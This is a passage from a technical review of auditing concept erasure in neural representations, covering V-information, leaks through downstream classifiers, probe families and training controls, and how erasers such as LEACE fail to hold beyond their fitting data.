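A held-out estimate of V-information can be negative, even though the true value can't, because the trained probe fits noise in the training set and so has a higher loss on new examples than the best member of V. If X' contains no information about C, a logistic regression with 768 weights and 10,000 training examples will have a held-out loss roughly 0.06 bits above the baseline, on average. A real leak of 0.05 bits could therefore go unnoticed. Auditors who average several runs should keep the negative values, since replacing them with zeros would make noise look like a leak.

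*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) allows for such errors by treating an estimate below 0.01 bits as no information. That tolerance is reasonable for a well-trained probe with plenty of data, but it is much smaller than the shift in this example.

### Why processing can make information readable

Processing X' without access to C can increase its V-information about C, but not its mutual information with C. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. For a family of ordinary language models, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the sender's plans. Decrypting it increases the V-information, although the mutual information stays the same.

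In the one-number example, squaring X' is enough to make some of the concept information available to a linear classifier. Logistic regression gets 0 bits from X' and 0.13 bits from X'², even though squaring discards the sign. A neural network can do something similar with two ordinary units, one that passes on positive values and one that passes on the size of negative values. Their sum is |X'|, which has different means for the two classes (0.80 and 1.60), so the next layer is no longer linearly guarded.

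Processing can't raise V-information if the functions in V can already include the processing. Suppose that for every f in V, the function that applies the processing step t and then f is also in V. Then any prediction a function in V can make from t(X'), some function in V can also make from X'. A linear function of a linear function is linear, so no rotation, rescaling or other affine map can raise linear V-information, but one nonlinear layer can.

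A linear audit of one layer therefore doesn't show what later layers can use. *LEACE* addresses this with "concept scrubbing", which applies an eraser at every layer in turn. If a nonlinearity makes the concept linearly readable again, the next eraser can remove it. The paper also claims that guardedness stops a network from using a concept, provided the family V is expressive enough relative to the network.

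### Erasers that consult the true label

In all these cases the information was already in X', and processing only made it easier to read. An eraser can also add information about C if it uses each example's concept label to edit that example. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, studied one such eraser, QLEACE (quadratic LEACE). It gives every class the same mean and covariance matrix, and they prove that no quadratic predictor can then beat a constant one under any convex loss. QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class to make the smallest possible edit.

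In the one-number example, QLEACE multiplies X' by 1.5 when C = 0 and by 0.75 when C = 1, so both classes become normal with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the result is independent of C.

QLEACE fails badly on some other distributions. Let C be balanced, and let X be ±1 when C = 0 and ±1 or ±2 when C = 1, with equal probabilities within each class. X is ±2 only when C = 1, but it can be ±1 in either class, so the mutual information is 0.31 bits. The standard deviations are 1 and 1.58, and QLEACE rescales both classes to 1.29. X' is then ±1.29 when C = 0 and ±0.82 or ±1.63 when C = 1. A trained quadratic probe does no better than a constant prediction, but each value of X' now occurs in only one class, so the mutual information has risen to 1 bit.

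Quirke and Belrose describe the equivalent problem for images. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so the images fill part of a box, and applying a separate map to each class gives each class a differently shaped box. They erased class information from the images in three datasets, then trained networks to predict the classes. In simple feedforward networks, QLEACE generally slowed learning more than LEACE did. Two modern architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, also learned slowly at first on CIFAR-10, but after about 16 epochs their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than that of networks trained on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring", and it also happened in every two- and three-layer feedforward network they trained on another dataset, CIFARNet.

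The area under the learning curve as the training set grows measures the overall difficulty of learning. On CIFAR-10 with normalised pixels, QLEACE raised this area from 7.14 to 11.41 for a feedforward network but lowered it from 5.09 to 1.67 for ConvNeXt. An auditor who used only the feedforward network, or who stopped training ConvNeXt after ten epochs, would have judged the erasure very effective.

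Quirke and Belrose also tried a variant, ALF-QLEACE, that applies the same projection to every image. It can't add information about the class, but it leaves some of the quadratic information in place. The variant begins by applying LEACE, yet in most cases the networks learned more easily from its output than from images edited with LEACE alone.

All these erasers, including LEACE, learn from labelled data, which isn't a problem in itself. It is a warning sign if an eraser also needs the concept label of each new example. He and colleagues mention another method with this requirement, post-hoc orthogonalization, which regresses the representations on the protected attributes and subtracts the fitted part.

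### Leaks through a downstream classifier

Ravfogel and colleagues use V-information to define successful erasure. An eraser ε-guards the representation against C, with respect to V, if I_V(X'→C) < ε. They also consider someone who trains a linear classifier for the task on X' and publishes only its predicted labels. These predictions can't contain more mutual information about C than X' does, but they can contain more linear V-information, because choosing the class with the highest score is nonlinear.

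Three values of X' are enough to show how. Half the population has X' = 0 and C = 1. The other half has C = 0, split evenly between X' = −1 and X' = 1. Both class means are 0, so X' linearly guards C. Now let a task classifier sort people into three professions, using the linear scores −2X', 1 and 2X':

| X' | C | Scores | Predicted profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2, 1, −2 | First |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | Second |
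| 1 | 0 | −2, 1, 2 | Third |

Everyone assigned to the second profession has C = 1 and nobody else does. A logistic regression given only the predicted profession recovers C with certainty, so linear V-information rises from 0 bits to 1 bit. Such an example needs at least three possible values of X', because with only two, equal class means force the classes to have identical distributions. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version for data that linear boundaries divide into regions, each containing a single value of C.

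They also prove that a task classifier with only two classes can't leak more than ε, but this result is weaker than it looks because it applies to a "discretised" family, whose members output one fixed probability on one side of a linear boundary and the complementary probability on the other. Applying a member of this family to a linear classifier's yes-or-no output is equivalent to applying another member directly to X', so the classifier adds no information that the family couldn't already extract from X'.

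Linear guardedness in the usual sense does not satisfy the theorem's assumption. In the three-value example, a two-class classifier could separate X' = 1 from the rest. All points with X' = 1 have C = 0, and two thirds of the rest have C = 1, so the prediction leaks 0.31 bits about C. The theorem still holds, because a discretised classifier on X' can already predict C with 75% accuracy, so X' was never guarded against that family of classifiers.

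If C is balanced and no discretised classifier can gain anything from X', then every linear cut must put the same fraction of both classes on a given side. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the two classes then have identical distributions. So when ε is zero, the guarantee for two-class classifiers requires X' to be fully independent of C, which LEACE doesn't provide.

A version based on accuracy is easier to use. If C is balanced and no linear classifier predicts it with accuracy above 50% plus ε, then a two-class task classifier gives each answer at similar rates in the two groups. The differences in these rates, added over both answers, are at most 4ε. The one-number example reaches this limit when cut at 1.36. The cut predicts C with 58% accuracy and assigns "yes" to 25% of the wide class and 9% of the narrow one. Linear guardedness equalises the two groups' average scores, but not the share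 of scores above a threshold.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios, after erasing gender from BERT representations with RLACE. Linear probes for gender then scored at most 2% above the majority baseline. For 15 random pairs of professions, ordinary two-class profession classifiers revealed far less about gender than the original representations contained. But when they trained a linear classifier specifically to choose labels that reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. Those labels didn't correspond to professions, so the experiment shows what an adversary could build rather than how much a typical profession classifier reveals.

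### Finding the examples that still leak

Like mutual information, V-information is an average, so a low value can hide the complete exposure of a few people. Ethayarajh and colleagues break it down by example, which can reveal such cases. If f is the best member of V with the representation and f₀ is the best without it, the pointwise V-information of an example is

PVI(x→c) = log₂ f[x](c) − log₂ f₀[∅](c)

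V-information is the average score over all examples. For a balanced concept, a person scores 1 bit if the probe assigns probability 1 to their correct concept value, and 0 if it assigns both values equal probability. In the one-number example with the quadratic family, a person with X' = 3 and C = 1 scores 0.90 bits. A person with X' = 3 and C = 0 scores −2.96 bits, because the probe assigns a high probability to C = 1.

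The breakdown matters for rare concepts. About 7.4% of the images in CANDID-PTX show a chest tube, so a patient who has one can score up to 3.8 bits, and a patient without one can score at most 0.11. Most of the scores in an average over all patients therefore come from patients without a tube. Auditors can also average over only the patients with tubes, or over any other group. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that such an average is not the group's own V-information, because training optimised the probe for the whole population.

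An auditor can score every example by splitting the data into five parts, scoring each part with a model trained on the other four, and computing the baseline from the label frequencies in those four parts. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, uses this procedure.

Large negative scores are also worth checking. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences in a grammar dataset were mislabelled. In an erasure audit, a low score might mean that the concept label is wrong, or that an attacker would confidently draw a false conclusion about the person being scored.

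The ranking is probably least reliable when erasure has worked well. Different models' scores for individual SNLI examples had correlations above 0.80, but the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65 on the grammar dataset, which contained less usable information. When almost no information is left, the highest scores may be mostly due to chance. Retraining the probe from different starting weights and on different subsets of the data would show whether the same people rank highest each time.

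### Whether V-information only renames probe loss

V-information often adds nothing numerically to the classifier bound on mutual information. Both are estimated as a baseline loss minus a probe's loss, so they give the same number when the probe and test set are the same. The general idea was not new in 2020 either, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that defines an entropy for every loss function. They say their contribution is to restrict the reader to bounded families, which also makes their error bound possible.

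Subtracting the baseline is useful because zero then means the same thing on every dataset, whereas chance accuracy is 50% on one and 63% on another. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls comparison on a common scale the framework's key strength, but subtracting a baseline doesn't require the rest of the theory.

The more important difference is that a probe's loss describes one trained probe, whereas V-information is a property of the representation, the concept and the family. An upper bound on V-information is therefore meaningful, and an auditor's estimate of it from a badly trained probe can be wrong. The distinction also matters for deployed systems. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) constructs two systems with the same 1 bit of V-information, one of which makes no classification errors while the other is wrong half the time.

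Naming the family also makes claims of erasure harder to overstate, because features that hide an attribute from one family may still reveal it to another. Xu and colleagues took features trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover the attribute with other families. On three datasets common in fairness research, the features usually leaked less to the family used in training than to the others.

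The objection is strongest when V is a family of neural networks, because nobody can tell whether training found the best member, and the reported number may describe only the probe that was trained. For logistic regression, the optimiser finds the best fit to the sample, so "0.01 bits of linear V-information" is a claim about all linear probes. The auditor still has to decide whether linear probes are the relevant ones.

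## Choosing the probe: family, capacity and training

Linear probes are rarely enough for a privacy audit, because the recipient of a representation can use other kinds of probe. The auditor needs a probe family expressive enough to recover the concept if it is still encoded, and a training procedure that finds a probe that does so. Several well-known erasures seemed to have removed a concept when tested with one probe, but a different probe later recovered it.

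### Erasures that failed a second probe

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to encode tweets as vectors and predict from them either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary, a small network, to predict the author's race from the same vectors, and adjusted the encoder to lower the adversary's accuracy. By the end of training, that accuracy was close to chance (50%). They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output. The new classifier predicted race with about 56% accuracy for the sentiment encoder and 63% for the mention encoder, compared with roughly 65% and 72% without an adversary. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries reduced the race information that a new classifier could recover, but did not reliably remove it.

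The adversary never trained on fixed representations, because each training step changed the encoder to increase the adversary's error as much as possible. Its score of 50% showed only that this particular adversary was failing at that point in training. A classifier trained afterwards uses fixed representations and can be trained for as long as necessary, so auditors now usually train a new probe once the erasure is finished.

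*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two ways of removing gender bias from word vectors. One deletes the gender direction from the vectors of gender-neutral words, and the other trains new vectors that confine gender to a single coordinate. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest male or female bias in the original vectors, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 88.9% for the first method and from 98.7% to 96.5% for the second.

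They also sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original bias of 92.5% of the words after the first method and 85.6% after the second. Words with the same bias had stayed near each other, as Levy and colleagues also found with RLACE.

A kernel can extend erasure to nonlinear information. It measures the similarity of two vectors, and using one amounts to replacing each vector with a longer list of features, such as all products of two coordinates, and then working linearly with those. In *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried this on gender in word vectors. Their erasure protected against classifiers that used the same kernel, but not reliably against neural networks or classifiers that used other kernels. They found no single kernel space that contained all the gender information.

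Protection against a probe with one set of features may not transfer to a probe with another. Suppose X' is −1 or 1 with equal probability when C = 0, and when C = 1 it is 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so a probe that uses X' and X'² learns nothing about C. Adding X'³ doesn't help, because its mean is 0 in both classes. But the mean of X'⁴ is 1 when C = 0 and 4 when C = 1, and a probe that uses X'² and X'⁴ can identify C every time.

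A Gaussian kernel does not avoid this problem for erasers such as kSAL. Two distributions with the same average Gaussian features must be identical, but this holds only when the features are computed from actual vectors. Kernel erasers edit the features themselves, and the edited features usually no longer correspond to any vector. Their averages match across the classes, but their variances and clusters may not, so another nonlinear classifier can still read the concept. Akbari and colleagues raise this objection to earlier kernel methods and note that linear erasure in the feature space would guarantee independence only if the features were roughly Gaussian.

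### Probes in current use

Recent audits use several kinds of probe. Most are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are neural networks with one or more hidden layers. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel (RBF-SVM) classifies an example by a weighted vote of training examples, giving nearby ones more influence. A nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) assigns the majority label of the closest training examples and needs no training. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

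*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) introduces an eraser that repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each representation in the direction that most weakens the probe, while staying close to directions in which natural representations vary. Its audit uses a smaller probe. The table compares this audit with those of Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues. Each group tested its own eraser. Differences are in percentage points, between probe accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the majority class.

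| Audit | Probe | Runs | Result after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avitan and colleagues | Two-layer MLP, 128 hidden units, up to 200 steps | New probe after each erasure step | 0.1 points from baseline on average, over 38 text settings |
| Akbari and colleagues | MLP with two hidden layers of 128, and RBF-SVM | 3 MLPs and 7 SVM settings, highest score reported | Close to baseline on all three text datasets |
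| Akbari and colleagues | MLP with five hidden layers of 128 | 3, highest reported | No more leakage than the probes above (Bias in Bios) |
| Akbari and colleagues | Random forest of 100 trees | 3 tree depths, highest reported | No more leakage than the probes above (Bias in Bios) |
| Simai and colleagues | MLP with five hidden layers of 128 | 3, highest reported | Bias in Bios +1.0 |
| Simai and colleagues | Four-layer MLP | 3 | Bias in Bios +1.9, DIAL-Mention +2.8, DIAL-Sentiment +1.0 |
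| Simai and colleagues | RBF-SVM | 7 settings | Bias in Bios +0.6, DIAL-Mention +5.9, DIAL-Sentiment +0.7 |
| Simai and colleagues | kNN | 2 settings | Bias in Bios +3.1, DIAL-Mention +7.2, DIAL-Sentiment −0.7 |

Simai and colleagues chose the five-layer MLP for their main results because it was the strongest probe in their search, and they conclude that their findings do not depend on the type of probe. That conclusion is reasonable for DIAL-Sentiment, where all three alternatives are within a point of the baseline, but harder to accept for DIAL-Mention. There, the most successful probe, which was also the simplest, reached 57.3% accuracy. For a balanced concept, this implies a leak of at least 0.015 bits, about six times the minimum implied by the MLP's 52.9%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because their permutation test drew 20 separate samples of 5,000 tweets from the held-out data.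 The simplest probe's success suggests that tweets in the same dialect remained slightly closer together, in a way the network could not fully exploit.

The kNN score on DIAL-Sentiment is below the baseline, but the classifier may still have detected real differences between the classes. When 63% of the examples belong to one class, a classifier can detect such differences and still make more errors than it would by always guessing the larger class.

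More layers don't necessarily make a stronger probe. In the audit by Akbari and colleagues, the five-layer MLP found no more than their default combination of a shallower MLP and an SVM. Random forests can also miss a leak that is spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates. Each split in a tree normally uses one coordinate, so no single split gains much, and the trees mostly fit noise.

Avitan and colleagues audit with a probe that has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, while the probes inside their eraser have 512 hidden units and train for 800 steps. If a representation has been edited until the larger network fails, a smaller network of the same kind will probably fail too, so the audit adds less evidence than one using a probe from another family would. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on a fixed probe protocol and do not guarantee that the concept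 is unrecoverable.

The clearest evidence for using several probe families comes from an erasure method that Akbari and colleagues did not adopt. They trained a four-layer encoder to remove gender in one pass, without their usual repeated refinement. Their MLP probes scored at chance on its output, while an SVM scored about 80%. When they applied their refinement step to reduce the number of dimensions, the MLPs did about as well as the SVM. The reduced representation could not contain information that the full one lacked, so the MLPs had missed gender information in the full representation. Akbari and colleagues also attribute this to training difficulty.

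### Planting a signal to test the probe

Training the same probe on X before erasure provides a simple positive control, like a laboratory sample known to contain the substance being tested for. If the probe can't predict the concept from X, its failure on X' means little. Simai and colleagues run this control in a simulation with a four-valued concept, where the probe predicts the concept easily from X and scores near the 25% chance level on X'.

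High probe accuracy on unerased representations shows that the code works and the labels are correct. It is only weak evidence that the probe is sensitive, because unerased concepts are usually easy to predict. On Bias in Bios, probes predict gender from unerased BERT representations with over 99% accuracy, but a probe could reach that accuracy and still miss a weak nonlinear signal that remains after erasure.

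A more demanding control plants a signal of known size in the erased representation:

1. Give every example a random label R, drawn by coin flip, so that R has nothing to do with X' or C.
2. Choose a random direction in the space and replace each example's component along it with fresh noise. Use a normal distribution with standard deviation s when R = 0 and 2s when R = 1.
3. Train the probe to predict R, with the same number of labels, the same settings and the same number of restarts as in the real audit.

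The altered representation contains exactly 0.13 bits about R, and the best possible predictor of R is right about 66% of the time, as in the one-number example. If the probe's accuracy on R stays at 50%, its failure to predict C doesn't rule out a leak of this size and kind. Because R is random, the planted signal is separate from any real information about C. Variations on this control can test for each of the common training failures.

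**Too few labels.** A leak spread over many dimensions takes many labels to find, even for a linear probe. Suppose the noise in each of d coordinates is independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the two class means lie a distance m on either side of their midpoint. A simple probe estimates the direction between the means from n balanced examples and guesses according to which side of the midpoint a new example falls on. Its estimated direction combines the true difference, of length m, with noise of length about √(d/n). Its accuracy is therefore about

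Φ(m²/√(m² + d/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 0.25, a reader who knows the true direction is right 59.9% of the time. In 768 dimensions, the trained probe reaches 53.0% with 1,200 examples, 56.0% with 7,200 and 59.3% with 100,000.

These sample sizes are realistic. Avitan and colleagues trained on 1,200 images with 768 numbers each, and on 7,200 texts with up to 5,376 numbers each. With 7,200 examples in 5,376 dimensions, this probe would reach only 52.8% accuracy. The image tests used 300 images, so the standard error of a score near 50% is almost 3 points, which is enough to hide the probe's small gain over chance.

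The appropriate control is a planted shift in the mean, just large enough that a perfect probe would find more leakage than the auditor will tolerate. If the actual probe misses the shift, the auditor needs to collect more labels or make a weaker claim. The auditor may not need more labels than a realistic adversary could obtain, but should state this assumption about the adversary explicitly.

**Early stopping.** Auditors often stop training when the validation loss has not improved for a few checks. This works badly after linear erasure. A network with smooth activations and small starting weights behaves almost like a linear model at first, and a linear model can learn nothing once erasure has made the class means equal. The loss can stay nearly flat until the hidden units become nonlinear enough to be useful. In the image networks that Quirke and Belrose trained after QLEACE, the loss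 dropped late, after about 16 epochs. A rule that allows only three checks without improvement, as in the audit by Avitan and colleagues, could end training during the flat period.

To test for this, an auditor can plant a signal that exists only in a combination of two directions. The auditor replaces the components along both with random noise, choosing the signs so that they agree 80% of the time when R = 1 and 20% of the time when R = 0. Together the two components carry 0.28 bits of information about R, though each carries none on its own. The auditor can then measure how long the loss stays flat before the probe learns the pattern, and set the stopping rule to wait much longer than that. Alternatively, the auditor can train for a fixed long period and keep the version with the lowest validation loss.

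Heavy regularization, which penalizes large weights, can make a probe miss concept information in a coordinate that the eraser has merely shrunk. If the coordinate is one hundredth of its original size, a linear probe needs a weight 100 times larger to make the same predictions, and a penalty on the squared weight becomes 10,000 times larger. The auditor can test for this problem by planting a signal in a direction where X' varies very little and checking whether the probe detects it. The auditor should also try a range of penalties, including almost none, and choose among them by validation loss.

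Erasers can change the scale and shape of a representation, so probe settings that suited X may not suit X' if the inputs are not rescaled after erasure. The problem is particularly severe for an RBF-SVM, which measures the similarity of two vectors as exp(−γD²), where D is the distance between them and the auditor chooses γ. Akbari and colleagues used values of γ from 0.5 to 10. Two unrelated vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of about 2, so γ = 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.37. If each of 768 coordinates instead has a variance of 1, the squared distance is about 1,536, and even γ = 0.5 gives a similarity too small for a standard 64-bit number to represent. The SVM can still memorise its training examples, but it gives practically the same answer for every new one.

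Auditors can avoid this by standardising the coordinates and choosing γ so that a typical pair of examples has a moderate similarity. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. both set the kernel width inside their erasers from the median distance, and the same rule works for probes. Before standardising, auditors should drop directions that the eraser has set to zero, since rescaling them would only magnify rounding errors.

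Neural network probes can also be sensitive to the scale of their inputs. Simai and colleagues tested MiMiC, a method that changes the mean and covariance of toxic text representations to match those of non-toxic ones. New probes trained on the changed representations detected the original toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. When they undid the MiMiC map and trained probes again, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Undoing the map is an affine transformation, which the first layer of a network can reproduce exactly. If they applied it to every representation alike, the best possible network was equally accurate in both cases, and the 13.6-point gap came from training. Probes were equally accurate before and after undoing two other methods, which fits this explanation because those methods only add a constant vector and so leave scale unchanged. Simai and colleagues present the MiMiC result as a warning that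 adversaries can invert a published map.

Another control is to take a representation that a probe can read, apply a known invertible map that rotates it and stretches some directions, and train the probe again. The map removes no information, so any large fall in the score comes from the probe or its settings.

Probe training begins from random weights, and some runs fail to find a signal that is present, so a single run can miss information that survived erasure. To decide how many runs to use, the auditor can plant a known signal and measure how often training finds it. If only 30% of runs find it, three runs will all miss it 34% of the time, while nine will all miss it 4% of the time. The auditor should pick the best run on validation data and score it on separate test examples, because the highest of nine test scores is inflated by chance.

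Restarts help less if the auditor also selects the most favourable version of the erasure. Simai and colleagues take the highest score from three probes, but they train the eraser with five random seeds and report the seed with the best trade-off between leakage and task accuracy. Avitan and colleagues test every erasure step on the test set. Among the steps that don't reduce accuracy on other concepts too far, they report the one whose probe came closest to baseline, which favours steps where the probe happened to do badly.

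The effect can be large. Suppose a leak lets probes predict a balanced concept with 52% accuracy, and each score has a standard error of 1 point, about what 2,400 test examples give. With 60 independent scores, there is about a 98% chance that at least one falls within half a point of 50%. Scores for successive steps on the same test set are far from independent, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. An auditor can avoid it by choosing the step first, then training new probes and scoring them on examples not used to choose it.

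### What planted signals can miss

A probe that reliably finds random planted signals could still miss the information left by a nonlinear eraser. Planted signals take only the forms the auditor thought to test, whereas the eraser leaves the information that was hardest for its own adversary to extract. If that adversary was a neural network, the remaining information may be unusually hard for other neural networks to extract.

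Partly erased representations make a harder and more realistic control. Avitan and colleagues used their audit probe on representations after LEACE, which removes differences in class means, and a second step that removes the largest differences in covariance. The probe still predicted gender at 14.8 points above baseline and response safety at 11.5 points above baseline, so it can detect some of the information that remains after both steps. The one-pass encoder that Akbari and colleagues tested would be a better control for a network probe, because it has a known leak that their own networks missed.

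Using probe families that learn in different ways also reduces the risk of missing surviving information. An eraser trained against a neural network won't necessarily hide the concept from k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which may be why kNN recovered the most concept information on DIAL-Mention. A reasonable minimum is therefore a linear probe, an MLP, an RBF-SVM and kNN, all with properly scaled inputs.

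### When a probe cannot fit its own training data

Akbari and colleagues argue that a flexible probe's failure to fit even its training data is stronger evidence of erasure than a low test score. They worry that an eraser might only interleave the classes in a complicated pattern, without making their distributions overlap. A flexible enough classifier could still separate the training examples in that case. After erasure with their method, a five-layer MLP's training and test accuracy both fell to near chance.

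Low training accuracy rules out overfitting as the cause of a low test score, but the optimiser may still have got stuck. The networks that missed the 80% leak had trouble training, and such networks often fit their training sets poorly too.

A probe can have high training accuracy even after successful erasure. Suppose X' is pure noise in 768 dimensions, with 1,000 training examples. A linear classifier can almost certainly separate the two classes perfectly, because any labelling of up to 769 points in general position is linearly separable, as are about half of all labellings of 1,538 points. A well-trained probe would therefore have 100% training accuracy even though X' contains no information about the concept. Akbari and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the classes in a finite, high-dimensional sample are unlikely to overlap so closely that no classifier can separate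 them, so the auditor must choose a reasonable level of classifier flexibility.

A probe's capacity is difficult to choose in advance, because a probe that is too flexible can fit any labels and one that is too limited can fit none. Retraining the same probe on shuffled concept labels gives a baseline. If the probe fits the true labels more closely than the shuffled ones, the representation probably contains information about the concept. If it fits both equally badly, the auditor should check whether it can fit a planted signal. Its failure on the true labels is evidence of erasure only if it can fit that signal, and only for patterns that are about as easy to learn.

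### Whether a strong probe learns the concept itself

Researchers who use probes to study language models often worry about the opposite problem, that a probe may be too powerful. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines this using control tasks, which give each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "run" might always be in category 7. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

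Hewitt and Liang used representations from ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and an MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. But on the control task, the linear probe scored about 71% and the MLP about 93%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity", so the linear probe had a selectivity of 26 points and the MLP 4.5.

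If an MLP can memorise arbitrary labels for words, its 97.3% accuracy doesn't show that ELMo organises words by part of speech. The representation may only identify the word, leaving the probe to learn which words are usually nouns. The linear probe's nearly identical score is better evidence about ELMo, because that probe is worse at memorising.

A leakage audit tests whether someone with X' can predict the concept for new people. A patient's representation still leaks the presence of a chest tube even if only a network that has learned a complicated rule from thousands of labelled X-rays can detect it, because an adversary can learn the same rule. How the information is organised in X' affects how difficult the attack is, but not whether it works.

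A powerful probe cannot create information about examples it has never seen, so its expected accuracy on new data is at most that of the best possible predictor using X'. Sampling error and probe selection can push a measured score above that limit, but enough test data and a separate validation set reduce both effects. Choosing a less powerful probe to improve selectivity would only make the audit more likely to miss a leak.

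Memorisation is a problem when the training and test sets overlap. Suppose a hospital has several X-rays of each patient, and some patients have images in both sets. A probe could identify a patient from X' and output the chest-tube label attached to that patient in training. The resulting test accuracy would reflect a real risk if the adversary already had labelled images of the same patients, but it would overstate what an adversary could learn about new patients.

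A control task can detect this. The auditor gives each patient a random label, trains the probe on some of each patient's images and tests it on the others. A score above chance means that X' makes patients recognisable. In that case, the auditor has to keep all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set to measure the risk to new patients.

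## Erasers that hold only on the data they were fitted to

Keeping all of a patient's images in the same data split stops a probe from scoring well by recognising patients. The data custodian (the organisation that holds the data and erases the concept) also fits the eraser to a sample, so the eraser needs similar care. LEACE makes the class means equal in that sample, but they usually differ slightly among people outside it.

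### Why the linear score on the fitting data is always 0.5

*LEACE* proves that an affine eraser X' = AX + b gives linear guardedness exactly when A maps the covariance between X and C to zero. Whoever fits the eraser doesn't know this covariance and has to estimate it from n labelled examples. The fitted A maps the estimate to zero, so the theorem guarantees linear guardedness on those n examples, treated as the whole population.

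This is why a logistic regression trained and scored on the fitting data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. It can do no better than give everyone the same score, and AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking. This happens no matter how strongly X encoded the concept or how badly the eraser works on new people.

This happens even with the previous section's 1,000 noise vectors, whose random labels a linear classifier can almost certainly separate. If a custodian fits LEACE to those vectors and labels, no linear classifier can separate the classes any more, because their means coincide. There was no concept to erase, so LEACE removed only a chance pattern in the sample. A linear probe's failure to fit its training data is therefore no evidence of erasure if the custodian fitted the eraser to the same data.

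Testing on new people doesn't solve this if the probe still trains on the eraser's fitting data. The probe learns zero weights, so it gives every new person the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5 even if the new people's class means are far apart. To detect that difference, an auditor has to train the probe on examples that weren't used to fit the eraser.

### How much of the mean difference remains

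He and colleagues estimate how far apart the class means remain in new data. They use whitened coordinates, in which each class has a variance of about 1 in every direction. Let δ be the true difference between the class means, and let p be the share of examples with C = 1. The estimate from n examples is δ + ξ, where ξ is sampling noise. The two class means come from np and n(1 − p) examples, so each coordinate of ξ has a variance of about

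1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p))

The eraser removes the direction of δ + ξ. Since δ = (δ + ξ) − ξ, and the eraser removes all of the first part, what remains of the true difference is −ξ without its component along the erased direction. That leaves d − 1 coordinates of noise, where d is the number of dimensions, with a total squared length of about

(d − 1)/(np(1 − p))

If δ is much longer than ξ, the remaining difference depends only on the number of dimensions, the number of examples and the balance of the classes, and not on the strength of the concept in the original representation.

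Suppose both classes are normally distributed. A reader who knew the direction of the remaining difference could score people along it and reach an AUROC of

Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p))))

The table gives this value for a balanced concept in 768 dimensions. The last column is an approximation for an attacker who must estimate the direction from 10,000 labelled examples of their own.

| Examples used to fit the eraser | Remaining squared difference | Best linear AUROC | AUROC of an attacker with 10,000 labels |
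|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.07 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

A trained attacker does worse because their estimate of the direction is noisy, like the simple probe's in the previous section. If the custodian used 10,000 examples and the attacker has 1,000, the attacker's AUROC is about 0.55, although 0.65 is possible. This is why He and colleagues treat the formula as a rough upper reference.

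The formula also overstates the leak for weakly encoded concepts, since erasing one direction can't increase the difference. When the noise is nearly perpendicular to δ, as it usually is in many dimensions, the remaining squared difference is about 1/(1/|δ|² + 1/|ξ|²). If |δ| is 2, the best linear AUROC before erasure is 0.92. LEACE fitted to 1,000 examples lowers it to about 0.82 on new data, which is below the 0.89 in the table but still far above the 0.5 it reaches on the data it was fitted to.

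Rare concepts are harder to erase because the custodian has to estimate one class mean from few examples. With 10,000 examples, the best linear classifier after erasure reaches an AUROC of 0.65 for a balanced concept but 0.82 for one that only 5% of people have.

Erasers hold better on new data when the representation has fewer dimensions. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Fitting LEACE to the four numbers lowered the average AUROC of a network's own output for the erased feature from 0.853 to 0.502. For the same number of examples, a linear reader's possible advantage over chance is about one sixteenth as large with d = 4 as with d = 768. A custodian with few labels could therefore reduce the representation to its 50 main directions of variation before erasing. With 1,000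 examples and a balanced concept, this would lower the best linear AUROC from 0.89 to 0.62, but it would also discard whatever the other 718 directions contribute to the task.

### Three readings of the same CelebA embeddings

He and colleagues scored the same erased face representations in three ways, averaging over 85 pairs of attributes for each of four image models:

| Probe | People it trained on | People it was tested on | AUROC |
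|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The eraser's fitting set | The same people | 0.5 |
| Linear | New people | Other new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network | New people | Other new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

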